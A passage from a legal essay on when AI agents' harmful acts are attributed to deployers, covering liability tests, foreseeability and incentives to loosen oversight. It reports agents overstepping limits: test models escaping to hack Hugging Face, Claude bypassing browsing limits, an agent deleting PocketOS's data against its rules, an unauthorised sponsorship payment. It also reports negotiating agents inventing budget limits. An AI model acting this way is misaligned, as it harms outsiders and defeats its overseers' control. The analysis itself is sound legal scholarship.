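The tool rule doesn't require a choice of level because it depends only on whose tool the software is. If a court extended employer liability to software, it would consider the right to direct the work, which the retailer has at every level whether or not it uses it. The conditioning test does apply at the level of the step, but here it applies to the carrier, and the agent told the carrier where to collect the parcel and by when. Only rules that require intent depend on what a person at the retailer thought about the particular act.

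This suggests that control over the goal is usually enough to attribute an act to the deployer, while fault often has to be found in a decision about the plan or the step. The deployer chooses how broad the goal is, which helps answer the objection that an agent told to "increase profits" could do nearly anything in pursuit of it. Gervais and Nay similarly argue that, for employer liability, a broad system prompt may widen the scope of employment to include everything the agent does to carry it out. A retailer that wants less exposure to liability can give its agent a narrower job.

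Basing responsibility on the goal works less well if the agent abandons that goal. The furniture retailer's agent never did, since even the refund, which slows deliveries, was an attempt to improve its assigned figures.

### Whether it matters that nobody could predict the act

The retailer will probably argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. This is irrelevant to the patented steps and the handover. It matters for the refund only if the customer should have realised that the retailer would not expect such an offer. It matters most for the supplier's system, because people who could not foresee an act are less likely to have intended it or been careless about it. Unpredictability is therefore mainly evidence about fault and seldom a reason to attribute the act to someone else.

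Gervais and Nay likewise deny that unpredictability is a complete defence, and add that a deployer is often better placed than the other side to know what its system can do. The second point is less convincing when a small shop rents a model from a large developer, since the shop may know little more about the model than its customers do. But the shop still decides whether to use the model and which accounts to connect to it.

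Foreseeability also depends on how precisely a court describes the event. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would enter a particular supplier's system on a particular afternoon, but it is much easier to predict that an agent with a target to meet will sometimes get around an obstacle in a way its deployer would have forbidden. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, which favours the supplier. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide blame between a developer and a user who could both foresee the same harm.

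### What happened after real incidents

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing left their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, who called the attack "almost entirely self-directed". OpenAI had set the test, but as far as outsiders can tell, the models chose Hugging Face as the target themselves. This resembles the entry into the supplier's system, because the deployer controlled the goal but not the step taken to reach it.

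OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). He accepted that the models were OpenAI's, but this does not amount to accepting legal liability. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Delangue ruled out a lawsuit because his 200-person company had neither the money nor the time.

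Stan (2026) wrote in early August, in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, that nobody was quite sure. A court may now have to consider the question. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court. La Télé's *Une ONG poursuit OpenAI après le piratage de Hugging Face* (2026) describes the suit as the first known case against an AI company over that summer's incidents. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion serious but the lawsuit baseless.

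The complaint addresses both attribution and fault. It states that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also alleges that employees or officers caused the access, either knowingly or through wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding knowledge). It says OpenAI had switched off the agents' cyber guardrails and given them tasks they couldn't solve as intended. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, it also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control.

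If LASST can prove those allegations, a court may not need to decide whether software can have intent, because people at OpenAI would have had the necessary state of mind. California bans the autonomy defence, so OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own, but it can still dispute causation and foreseeability (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026, *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*).

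The court could also dismiss the case without deciding whether the agents' actions count as OpenAI's. The agents didn't attack LASST, which bases its right to sue on the resources it spent responding to OpenAI's conduct, and the court may decide that this isn't enough.

The incidents Anthropic reported involved smaller actions on outside websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around limits on its own browsing tool. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

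Under the tool rule, the message to the police would be Anthropic's own. A claim or charge that required someone to have known the message was false would face the same difficulty as the supplier's claim, because it seems no person at Anthropic wrote or approved it.

Anthropic was both developer and deployer, so it had no supplier to blame. It briefed the White House, notified each government agency involved and described the real-world impact as minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic treated the problem as its own, but these steps don't amount to an admission that it owes anyone damages. No lawsuit over these particular actions by Claude appears to have followed.

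Anthropic had disclosed more serious cybersecurity incidents earlier in the year. It wrote that the models involved "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given", and that some of them tried to stop the task. If Anthropic's assessment of its own models is right, they did the assigned job in a way nobody had approved. A court that looked at the goal would easily attribute those acts to Anthropic, but a court that required control over each step might not.

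In the PocketOS incident of 2026, an AI agent deleted a company's data. When the business that loses data is also the agent's deployer, attributing the deletion to the deployer means only that the business harmed itself. It can recover the loss only from a supplier, and its contracts with the developer and the data host are likely to matter more than any attribution test. If the business also held its customers' data, those customers could still have claims against it.

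### Gervais and Nay's five factors

The supplier's claim is difficult because the agent's conduct looks deliberate although no person deliberated. Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors when deciding whether to treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional:

1. autonomy and initiative, or how far the agent's conduct went beyond what a person told it to do;
2. goal persistence, or whether it adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing its objective;
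3. inducement of reliance, or whether its designers made it seem trustworthy or caring;
4. opacity, or whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did;
5. deployment context, with a lower threshold in areas such as finance and healthcare or when children use the system.

The paper uses two experiments to support the factors on autonomy and persistence. In one, an agent had to build a small server program that checked who was using it. While the agent worked, the test environment created up to four kinds of problem: missing software, refused file permissions, a conflict over a network port and corrupted settings. The order and severity of the problems varied randomly over 50 trials.

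The agent sometimes gave up, but it never replaced the goal in any of the 50 trials. When a command failed, it rarely just repeated it and instead tried other methods, sometimes switching to another programming language. It succeeded more often when all four problems occurred together than when the problems were mild. Gervais and Nay suggest that severe problems forced it to abandon a failing approach, whereas mild ones encouraged small repairs. In some of the runs they counted as failures, the agent had written complete code, but the environment prevented it from running.

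In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep the cost down, preserve flexibility and obtain the source code. The seller's agent had to maximise revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a contract template or a list of tactics.

All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, typically in less than half the permitted rounds. The contracts included terms that appeared in neither agent's instructions. The agents also made extreme opening offers, invented budget limits, and claimed cost constraints that nobody had given them. The furniture retailer's agent would likewise be inventing a limit if it told the carrier that it could not pay more than $12 when the retailer had set no such limit.

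These results are good evidence that an agent can form a strategy its deployer never specified while still pursuing the assigned goal, but weaker evidence that agents keep to their goals in general. Zero changes of goal in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and a coding task full of technical faults gives an agent little reason to pursue anything else. The bargaining tactics were the agents' own only in the sense that nobody had put them in the instructions, since they are familiar tactics that a language model could have learned from its training data.

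There are other reasons for caution. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as a further example of autonomy, but it also means that an AI agent did much of the judging of AI agents. Nay also has a commercial interest in the subject, as the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which is building what Nay calls legal infrastructure for AI agents (Nay 2026). The experiments would be fairly easy for others to repeat.

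The factors conflict when applied to the supplier's system. The agent went well beyond its instructions and kept going when it had no permission, which favours treating the entry as intentional. But the supplier never relied on the agent, and furniture delivery is not an especially sensitive setting. Opacity depends on the set-up, because only the reviewed retailer has a log. The proposal does not weight the factors, so two judges could reach opposite results on the same facts.

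Under the autonomy factor, the case for calling an agent's conduct intentional grows stronger as the agent departs further from its instructions, even though the evidence that any person intended that conduct grows weaker. Gervais and Nay can answer that they are assigning intent for a legal purpose, not trying to discover it. They also accept that conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. That distinction is hard to maintain under the anti-hacking statute because the same wording supports both civil claims and criminal charges.

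Lee and colleagues, who are practising lawyers, find the factors useful for organising evidence but note that no recognised legal test includes them yet. Even if courts adopted them, the factors would hardly matter for three of the retailer's four acts, because neither the patent owner nor the customer has to prove intent.

### The Operational Agency framework

*Operational Agency* starts from similar observations but uses them to trace the fault of people and companies. It treats the agent's pursuit of goals as a substitute for the intent a court would look for in a person, its predictions as a substitute for foresight, and its safety design as a substitute for the standard of care. A diagram maps the causal links between the software, its developers, the deployer and the users, so that a court can divide the blame among them.

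For the supplier's system, a court would examine whether the agent was deliberately trying to get in, whether it had predicted that the retailer lacked permission, and whether anything in its design should have stopped it. The court would use the diagram to connect those findings to the developer that trained the agent to persist, the manager who approved the plan and whoever connected the browser. This approach is more useful than the five factors when several companies shaped the agent, because it traces the software's behaviour to particular human decisions.

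The diagram can show that the training contributed to the entry, but not that the developer knew of it or intended it. A developer may have made an agent persistent without knowing that anyone would connect it to a browser. The framework is meant to organise evidence within existing law, so the supplier would still have to prove whatever state of mind the statute requires.

The bare-goal set-up also gives a court much less to analyse, because without a log the court can only guess what the agent was predicting when it entered the system. The court can still examine the safety design, and may find that the retailer set no limits and required no approvals. The framework is therefore likely to help a supplier that claims carelessness more than one that has to prove intent.

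### The account based on planning

Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intention through plans. On Bratman's theory, unlike a mere wish, an intention to catch the 8 p.m. train rules out going to a concert across town at the same time and guides smaller decisions, such as when to leave home. In his account, when people act together, their plans fit together, they respond to each other and stay committed to the joint activity, and each knows that the other is doing so.

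Yao does not claim that AI agents really share plans with people. The argument is that they imitate shared planning well enough for people to rely on them, so a court can look for the point at which the imitation broke down. Yao would have the court examine the particular harmful step using four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a recorded chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step in an ordinary way?
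- Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
- Was it a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects outsiders, taken without confirmation?

The retailer set the agent a goal, and finding out when the chairs would arrive is an ordinary way to pursue it. But the agent had no permission to enter the supplier's system, and it took a high-risk step without confirmation. On Yao's account, it therefore used an unauthorised means to reach an authorised goal, and it would have been on a frolic only if it had replaced that goal with one of its own.

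This proposal is the clearest of the three on the level of control required. The agent's step must be connected to the goal, but the deployer need not have controlled every step. The proposal also lets a court treat parts of the same incident differently. Yao discusses a coding agent that, according to a software maintainer, published a personal attack in February 2026 after its code was rejected. The operator had given the agent a lawful general task, but the agent departed from that task when it wrote the attack, and the set-up let it publish without review.

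Yao's account is less persuasive about who should pay. When a user sets only the goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, so the user generally isn't liable for those means. The developer or deployer that didn't adequately limit the agent would be liable instead. But a retailer that gives the agent a one-sentence instruction still has the right to control how the work is done, as an employer does. Even under Yao's account, the furniture retailer might be liable, because it is both the user and the deployer.

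One of Yao's real examples, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, shows the problem from the outsider's side. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

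Yao argues that a general request for access should not authorise a payment that large, which is a reasonable view of what Heyneman wanted. But the organisers could argue that he had let the agent negotiate for him and that they could not have known its limits, much as the retailer's customer could not know whether anyone had approved her refund. Yao's account is about torts, so it does not settle whether the organisers could have held Heyneman to the contract.

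Yao also suggests that a user who makes an informed and specific choice to switch an agent to an autonomous mode could bear more of the blame, but that a general permission to send replies would not cover inventing accusations about someone. Yao expects developers or deployers to keep reliable logs, and would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging if the records are missing. In the bare-goal set-up, the retailer probably controlled the logging, so if the log were missing, the supplier could ask the court to assume that it would have shown a chain from the late deliveries to the supplier's stock system.

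## Whether the tests reward loose oversight

If a deployer is responsible only for what it controls, every instruction or approval it gives is more evidence against it. Supervising less would then reduce its risk of liability, even though it would make harm more likely. Kolt quotes Oliver's earlier warning that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

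The worry that liability tests reward loose oversight is older than AI. In *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, Van Loo (2020) writes that the desire to avoid liability determined the shape of the modern business organisation. Companies now rely heavily on outside sales agents, delivery services and debt collectors.

### A simple model

Suppose a deployer cares only about money. It will choose the level of oversight with the lowest total of:

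oversight cost + (probability of attribution × probability of harm × loss)

Society's cost is the same without the attribution term, because an injury is just as costly whoever ends up paying for it:

oversight cost + (probability of harm × loss)

The table uses invented figures for a possible loss of $1 million.

| Oversight | Harm | Attribution | Deployer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
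|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| $10,000 | 3% | 90% | $37,000 | $40,000 |
| None | 10% | 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $10,000 | 3% | 100% | $40,000 | $40,000 |

In the first two rows, the deployer saves $7,000 by leaving the agent alone, which costs society an extra $60,000. In the last two rows, attribution is certain, and the deployer chooses to oversee the agent because doing so saves it $60,000.

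Oversight can cost the deployer more than it saves even when it lowers expected liability. Here it costs $10,000 and lowers that liability by $3,000, from $30,000 to $27,000.

Attribution also doesn't have to be certain for the deployer to choose oversight. If the chance of attribution were 30% with or without oversight, the deployer would expect to pay $30,000 without it and $19,000 with it. With these figures, oversight is cheaper at any constant chance above about 14%. The deployer has an incentive to avoid oversight because supervising makes attribution much more likely.

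### Which tests respond to loosening

The tool rule has no such jump, which is why the furniture retailer's two set-ups had such similar results. Loosening oversight doesn't change apparent authority either, because outsiders can't see how closely anyone watches the agent.

Loosening oversight can make an autonomous agent's actions more likely to count as the deployer's. A vague instruction usually gives a legal agent wider implied authority than a precise one, and a broad job widens the scope of employment. A company that gives a business partner an equal say, instead of keeping the final decision, may meet the remaining requirement for a joint enterprise.

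The conditioning test does reward looser terms, because the patent owner must prove that the defendant set the manner or timing of the step. A shop that tells couriers how and when to photograph a parcel has done so, but a shop that accepts any reasonable proof of delivery probably hasn't. The shop benefits only by relaxing its terms with the courier, not by supervising its own AI agent less closely.

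Loosening oversight can also affect whether someone counts as an independent contractor. Suppose the shop stops running its debt-collecting agent and hires a small company that uses its own agent to do the job. The shop pays the company a share of whatever it recovers and gives up any right to direct the work. The company now looks like an independent contractor, so the shop is generally not vicariously liable if the company's agent sends a libellous email.

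Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, argue that vicarious liability discourages organisations from controlling the people who work for them, even where control would be an efficient way to prevent harm. They add that it encourages organisations to hire contractors who are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay damages.

In the model, a contractor with few assets has less reason to pay for oversight. If the collection company has only $100,000, it can never pay more than that, so even if attribution is certain, its expected liability is $10,000 without oversight and $3,000 with it. The company won't pay for oversight because it would cost $10,000 and reduce expected liability by only $7,000.

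The jump from 30% to 90% is therefore unrealistic for an agent that a deployer runs on its own systems, unless courts replace the tool rule with a test based on control. It is more plausible when another company stands between the deployer and the agent. Even under the tool rule, though, a deployer that keeps no records may lower its chance of paying by making the claim harder to prove.

### What the judges accepted in *BMC*

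The Federal Circuit acknowledged in *BMC* that requiring direction or control may sometimes allow companies to use "arms-length agreements to avoid infringement". But it thought a looser rule would do more damage, because patent owners could then bypass the safeguards in the rules on helping others infringe.

One safeguard is that inducement requires specific intent. Contributory infringement covers supplying components or materials for an infringing use. It requires knowledge and doesn't apply if the components or materials have substantial lawful uses.

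The judges' other reason is that patent owners can usually write claims whose steps a single company would perform. This is a reasonable answer to an owner who could foresee how companies would divide the work, but a less satisfactory one to someone who wrote a claim before AI agents could buy individual steps from strangers. It does not justify avoiding liability in tort, because a person whom an agent libels had no chance to protect themselves through drafting.

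The admission also applied only to independent companies. The judges still held companies responsible for steps they contract out, and did not suggest that a company could avoid infringement by ignoring its own software. The conditioning test has since made some arm's-length arrangements riskier.

### Franchisors who stepped back

Franchising offers some evidence that businesses give up control to avoid liability. A franchisor, such as a fast-food chain, licenses its brand to independent owners (franchisees), who hire their own staff. Under US labour law, the franchisor may count as a joint employer of those workers and share legal responsibility for how the franchisee treats them.

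Oxford Economics' *Potential Consequences of the NLRB Joint Employer Rule* (2023) traces how the National Labor Relations Board, which administers the main federal statute on unions, has repeatedly changed its test for joint employers. From 1984, a company counted as a joint employer only if it exercised direct control over another company's workers. In 2015, in *Browning-Ferris*, the Board decided that indirect control, or a right of control that the company had never used, could be enough. It went back to requiring exercised control in 2020 and proposed dropping that requirement again in 2022.

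The International Franchise Association's *The Economic Impact of an Expanded Joint Employer Standard* (2019) describes 77 interviews with franchisors, franchisees and their advisers about the effects of the 2015 decision. Seventy-one of the 77 reported "defensive distancing", including all 28 franchisors. Several franchisors had cut back or stopped training and support on subjects such as personnel practices and legal updates. One franchisor had learned of a video in which a franchisee's employee mistreated a customer's pet. The franchisor feared that recommending any discipline would make it a joint employer, and that saying nothing would damage the brand.

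These interviews are evidence of how franchisors explained their behaviour, but poor evidence of how much the law changed it. The association interviewed its own members and was trying to persuade the Board to narrow the test. It didn't compare them with businesses that the decision didn't affect. The economist who designed the interviews worked for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and his analysis produced the association's headline estimate that the decision cost franchising as much as $33.3 billion a year.

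A later survey was less one-sided. When the association asked franchisees how their franchisors would respond to the 2022 proposal, 21% expected less support, 22% expected more control, 20% expected no change, and 38% didn't know. Oxford Economics, which the association had commissioned, explains that a franchisor could reduce its risk either by stepping back or by supervising franchisees more closely to prevent violations. The model predicts closer supervision when a company expects to be liable anyway.

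Franchisors had some reason to expect more claims. According to Oxford Economics, the Board received an average of 8.5 joint-employer cases a month in the decade before July 2014, when its general counsel authorised complaints against McDonald's. The average was 27.0 over the next four years and 13.8 after the Board proposed a narrower test in 2018. But the legal test was not the only cause, since case numbers had begun to rise steeply after 2012 and the International Franchise Association itself attributes many of the cases to a union campaign against fast-food chains.

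Lawyers advise clients with these tests in mind. When the Labor Department proposed its own joint-employer rule in 2026, Foley & Lardner's *A New DOL Joint Employment Rule?* told franchisors to audit their operational control and "scrub" their contracts. After the Board narrowed its test in 2020, Faegre Drinker's *NLRB Tightens Standard for Joint Employer Status* predicted that franchisors would be able to offer more support and guidance.

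A company can also appear to give up more control than it really does. *Franchisor Power as Employment Control* examines 44 contracts that leading fast-food franchisors used in 2016, along with records from legal proceedings against McDonald's and Domino's. It argues that courts have largely closed off joint-employer claims against franchisors without taking seriously franchisors' power over franchisees and working conditions. If that is right, a test based on formal control lets franchisors avoid liability while keeping most of their power.

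### Insurers that kept control

US health insurers found a way to control doctors' work without being liable for it. Managed care organisations, which are insurers that try to influence treatment, typically review a doctor's proposed treatment in advance and refuse to pay if they consider it experimental or medically unnecessary. Most engaged doctors as independent contractors, so they usually weren't liable for the doctors' negligence. Federal law also generally protected them from claims over their own negligent refusals.

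Arlen and MacLeod's *Torts, Expertise, and Authority* cites a finding that by 1997 only 2% of health plans still worked in the traditional way, with no review of doctors' treatment decisions. Insurers didn't have to loosen their control to avoid liability, because the law treated doctors as contractors even when insurers intervened heavily.

The article analyses the consequences with a mathematical model rather than patient data. In the model, doctors decide how much to invest in expertise, which makes accidental errors less likely, and insurers decide how often to overrule the doctors. No contract can settle either choice in advance. Without liability, doctors invest too little and insurers may interfere too much. If the insurer is liable for all negligence, including the doctors', ordinary damages are enough for an efficient result.

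In this model, interference always lowers the quality of treatment, although some of it is worthwhile because it saves money. Oversight can also make an AI agent's conduct worse. A manager may edit every email the debt-collecting agent drafts to make them more threatening, not to correct errors. The simple model above assumes that oversight prevents harm, but a deployer that is liable for all harm also has a reason to choose oversight that prevents it.

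### Prodigy and its moderators

Two early internet cases gave online services a strong reason not to moderate. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York compared CompuServe to a bookshop. CompuServe hadn't reviewed a newsletter before it appeared on one of its forums, and the court held that the company wasn't liable for a libel it had no reason to know about.

Prodigy, a competitor, advertised itself as suitable for families. It had content guidelines, software that screened messages for offensive language, and people who could delete posts. In 1994 an anonymous user accused the securities firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on one of its message boards. A New York state judge held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that Prodigy's controls on content made it a publisher, with the same responsibility for libel as a newspaper. Under this ruling, Prodigy would have been safer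 from libel claims if it had never tried to remove anything.

Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts, whether or not the service moderates. The statute is good evidence that lawmakers took the incentive seriously, but it doesn't show how many services would have stopped moderating, because Congress passed it less than a year after the ruling.

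In the model's terms, Congress set attribution at zero with or without oversight. That removed the penalty for moderating but created no legal reward for it, so services needed other reasons to moderate, such as what users and advertisers wanted. Under the invented figures, a deployer with no other motive would save $10,000 by not supervising.

### A right of control that nobody uses

An employer can't escape vicarious liability merely by failing to supervise, because the test is whether it has the right to control the work. Dalley quotes a Restatement comment that employers "retain a right of control, however infrequently exercised". Her example is a company's executives, who are employees even though the board of directors rarely uses its legal power to tell them how to do their jobs.

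Copyright law has a similar rule. Klarquist notes that the *Akamai* judges cited *Grokster*, a 2005 Supreme Court case about file sharing, where the justices described a vicarious infringer as someone who profits from infringement while "declining to exercise a right to stop or limit it". But the *Akamai* judges then adopted a conditioning test under which the defendant must actually have set the manner or timing of a step. The argument that an unused right to control can still create liability therefore answers the incentive concern well in employment law but less well in patent law. Diamantis's and Yao's proposals for AI may have the same weakness as the patent test.

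The franchising evidence shows another limit, because franchisors reported reducing their involvement even though *Browning-Ferris* had made unused rights relevant. When a company no longer benefits from using a right less, it can try to give the right up.

A deployer would find it difficult to give up control of its own AI agent convincingly. It could promise the developer never to interfere, but it would still hold the passwords and could change the instructions whenever it liked. It would have to hand the agent over to another company, like a shop that hires a debt collector. Some supervision may still be safe. The federal appeals court that reviewed *Browning-Ferris* in 2018 allowed the Board to consider unused rights of control but told it to disregard routine features of contracts between companies.

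Dalley argues that the real distinction is that an employee is part of the hirer's business, while a contractor runs a separate one. In her view, control is mainly evidence of which is the case. A court that adopted this view would have little reason to reward loose supervision, since an AI agent has no business of its own.

Kolt suggests allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and to pay for it afterwards. A deployer that could have stopped its agent would gain nothing by choosing not to. But Kolt would measure the ability to prevent harm partly by access to information, such as safety test results. A company might then run fewer tests, unless courts also counted the information it could easily have obtained.

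### Switching the agent off

Another reply is that a deployer can hardly claim to lack control over software that it can turn off. This is persuasive when the agent runs on the deployer's systems and needs the deployer's credentials, but less so when the agent can finish the harmful act in seconds, because the deployer may not notice in time to stop it.

The power to end work is also different from the power to direct it. A shop can cancel a removal firm's job halfway through without becoming the employer of the firm's driver. An off switch alone would be fairly weak evidence that a deployer has an employer's control. Most deployers can also rewrite the agent's instructions and take away its tools, but a customer who buys results from a host may only be able to cancel.

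### What loosening costs the deployer

Giving up control has drawbacks in ordinary business. Dalley lists what a principal loses by hiring a contractor instead of an employee. The contractor isn't available whenever the principal wants, works at their own pace and often serves other customers. A contractor who finds a faster way to do the job usually keeps the benefit.

These drawbacks protect the public to some extent, because they discourage companies from turning every employee into a contractor. Most of the drawbacks disappear when the worker is software. An unsupervised AI agent still works for its deployer at any hour, and the deployer keeps the benefit if the agent becomes faster. A deployer therefore gives up much less than an employer would by loosening its supervision.

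The deployer still bears the cost of mistakes that hurt its own business, such as selling a product at half price or deleting its own data. Suppose every harmful incident in the model also costs the deployer money through lost customers and repairs, whether or not a court attributes the harm to it. Oversight prevents seven incidents in every hundred runs, and the deployer was saving $7,000 a run by not supervising, so it will choose oversight if these losses exceed $100,000 per incident.

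A deployer may well reach that figure if its agent mainly endangers its own customers, but may not if the agent mainly endangers strangers, such as the owners of websites it visits. Franchisors also have a strong commercial reason to keep control, because they can lose their trademarks if they stop policing quality. The International Franchise Association nevertheless reported that franchisors had widely distanced themselves from their franchisees, though some of the cost fell on the franchisees, who had to replace the lost support themselves.

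Some rules also punish loosening directly, among them negligence, wilful blindness and certain statutes, which makes it less attractive than these figures suggest.

### When full attribution deters useful agents

Full attribution can discourage deployers from using agents that would do more good than harm. Suppose the agent in the model earns its deployer $35,000 and saves customers another $20,000. With oversight, its total cost is $40,000, so society gains $15,000 from using it. But if the deployer has to pay the whole $40,000, it loses $5,000 and won't use the agent.

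The rule that rewards loose oversight does worse because it leads the deployer to run the agent unsupervised. With attribution at 30% for unsupervised agents and 90% for supervised ones, the deployer makes $5,000 by doing so, while society loses $45,000.

A constant rate of 50% would avoid both problems. With oversight, the deployer would pay $25,000 and make a profit of $10,000. Without oversight it would pay $50,000, so it would supervise. Courts can't attribute half an act, but a statute that capped damages at $500,000 would produce the same figures. But injured people would bear half of their losses. The deployer might be able to charge customers for some of the $20,000 they save. It could then afford full attribution without a cap.

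Employers are already vicariously liable for their staff and still hire people. Full attribution would give them a reason to prefer employees to software only if it made them liable for more of the software's mistakes than of an employee's. That could happen if a court held deployers liable even when the software's conduct was not careless.

Arlen and MacLeod show that excessive damages also distort people's choices when even careful people sometimes make accidental errors, because everyone then risks having to pay. In a simple account of negligence, excessive damages do little harm because a careful person never has to pay them. AI agents also make accidental errors, so their deployers could face the same problem.

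There is little direct evidence of deterrence. In the survey that Oxford Economics analysed, 66% of franchisees expected the broader joint-employer test to make it harder to enter franchising, but this was a prediction by people with a stake in the outcome. Kolt raises a related concern that if the law holds specialised agents to a higher standard of care than general ones, large developers may avoid building them. Companies with fewer resources might then build them, and their agents could be less safe.

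## Rules that apply even without control

If a deployer stops supervising its AI agent, a claim against it that depends on control may be weaker, but the decision to stop can itself be wrongful. A deployer can also be legally responsible because of what it chose not to know, or because it had a duty it could not delegate.

### Carelessness in choosing, configuring and supervising

*AB 316*, a California Legislature analysis of a 2025 bill, lists what a plaintiff must prove in a negligence case in that state: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant breached it, and the breach was the actual and proximate cause of an injury that resulted in damages. With AI, the breach is oversight or deployment that falls below a reasonable standard. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the agent's act counts as the deployer's, because the carelessness is the deployer's own.

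The careless decision may come long before the harm. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, explains how the agent in the PocketOS incident deleted the company's data. The agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. A file that had nothing to do with the task contained a token for PocketOS's cloud account, and with it the agent erased the storage holding the live database. The backups were lost too. All this took about nine seconds and broke safety rules that PocketOS had given the agent.

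Nobody watching the screen could have reacted in time. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. A rental business suing over lost bookings would do better to ask why the agent had access to such a powerful token. It could also ask why the cloud provider didn't require a second confirmation.

Under a well-known test from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. In the earlier model of a deployer's incentives, $10,000 of oversight reduced expected harm by $70,000, from $100,000 to $30,000, so leaving it out was careless. If every victim of that carelessness sued and won, the deployer would expect to pay at least $70,000, much more than the cost of oversight.

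Supervising an agent helps a deployer defend against a negligence claim, but under a control test it can be evidence against the deployer. Lee and colleagues advise companies to keep records of testing, access limits and approval steps, which can help distinguish a reasonably supervised agent from an unmanaged one. Official guidance may influence what courts consider reasonable. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners have urged organisations to give agents only the access they need, monitor them and keep people involved. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports a warning from another firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, that care which seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards become established.

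### Predictable harm from an unpredictable act

A careless deployer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. Courts generally limit liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. In an illustration from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, so the hunter isn't liable for the broken toe.

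A defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if it happened in an unforeseeable way. In the Scottish case *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while two boys were playing there, and the vapour exploded and burned one of them. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

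A shop that lets its debt-collecting agent send emails unchecked can foresee false accusations. If the agent emails a customer's running club and falsely accuses her of theft, the harm is of a foreseeable kind, even though the shop could not have guessed the recipient. If the email makes her phone buzz and she falls off a ladder, her injury is not a foreseeable kind of harm.

The shop has a better argument if the agent does something of a different kind, such as breaking into another company's network, though each published incident weakens that argument. Courts can work through these questions without first deciding what an AI is. Lee and colleagues cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot. A federal court in Florida let several claims proceed based on allegations, including some about product design and foreseeability,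 without deciding whether the allegations were true.

### When reasonable care is not enough

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to outsiders. In the model, three runs in a hundred cause $1 million of harm even with oversight. If that oversight was all that reasonable care required, the deployer owes these victims nothing in negligence, although it chose to run the agent and kept the profits.

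A careful driver who hits someone is not negligent. One justification for this rule is that most people impose similar risks on each other by driving. That justification is weaker for AI agents, because a company may run thousands of them while many of the people they could harm run none.

US law holds people liable, without proof of fault, for harm caused by some activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out, such as blasting with explosives. The rule applies only if the risk is highly significant and the activity is not in common use. Running an agent built to break into computer networks might qualify, but running one that collects debts or answers customers almost certainly would not.

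Even when a deployer was careless, the victim may get nothing. US courts often refuse negligence damages for financial losses that don't involve injury or property damage, and many of the mistakes an AI agent can make cost people only money. The victim must also prove that better supervision would have prevented the harm. If a competent reviewer would have missed the agent's error, the lack of a reviewer did not cause the loss.

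### Deliberately avoiding knowledge

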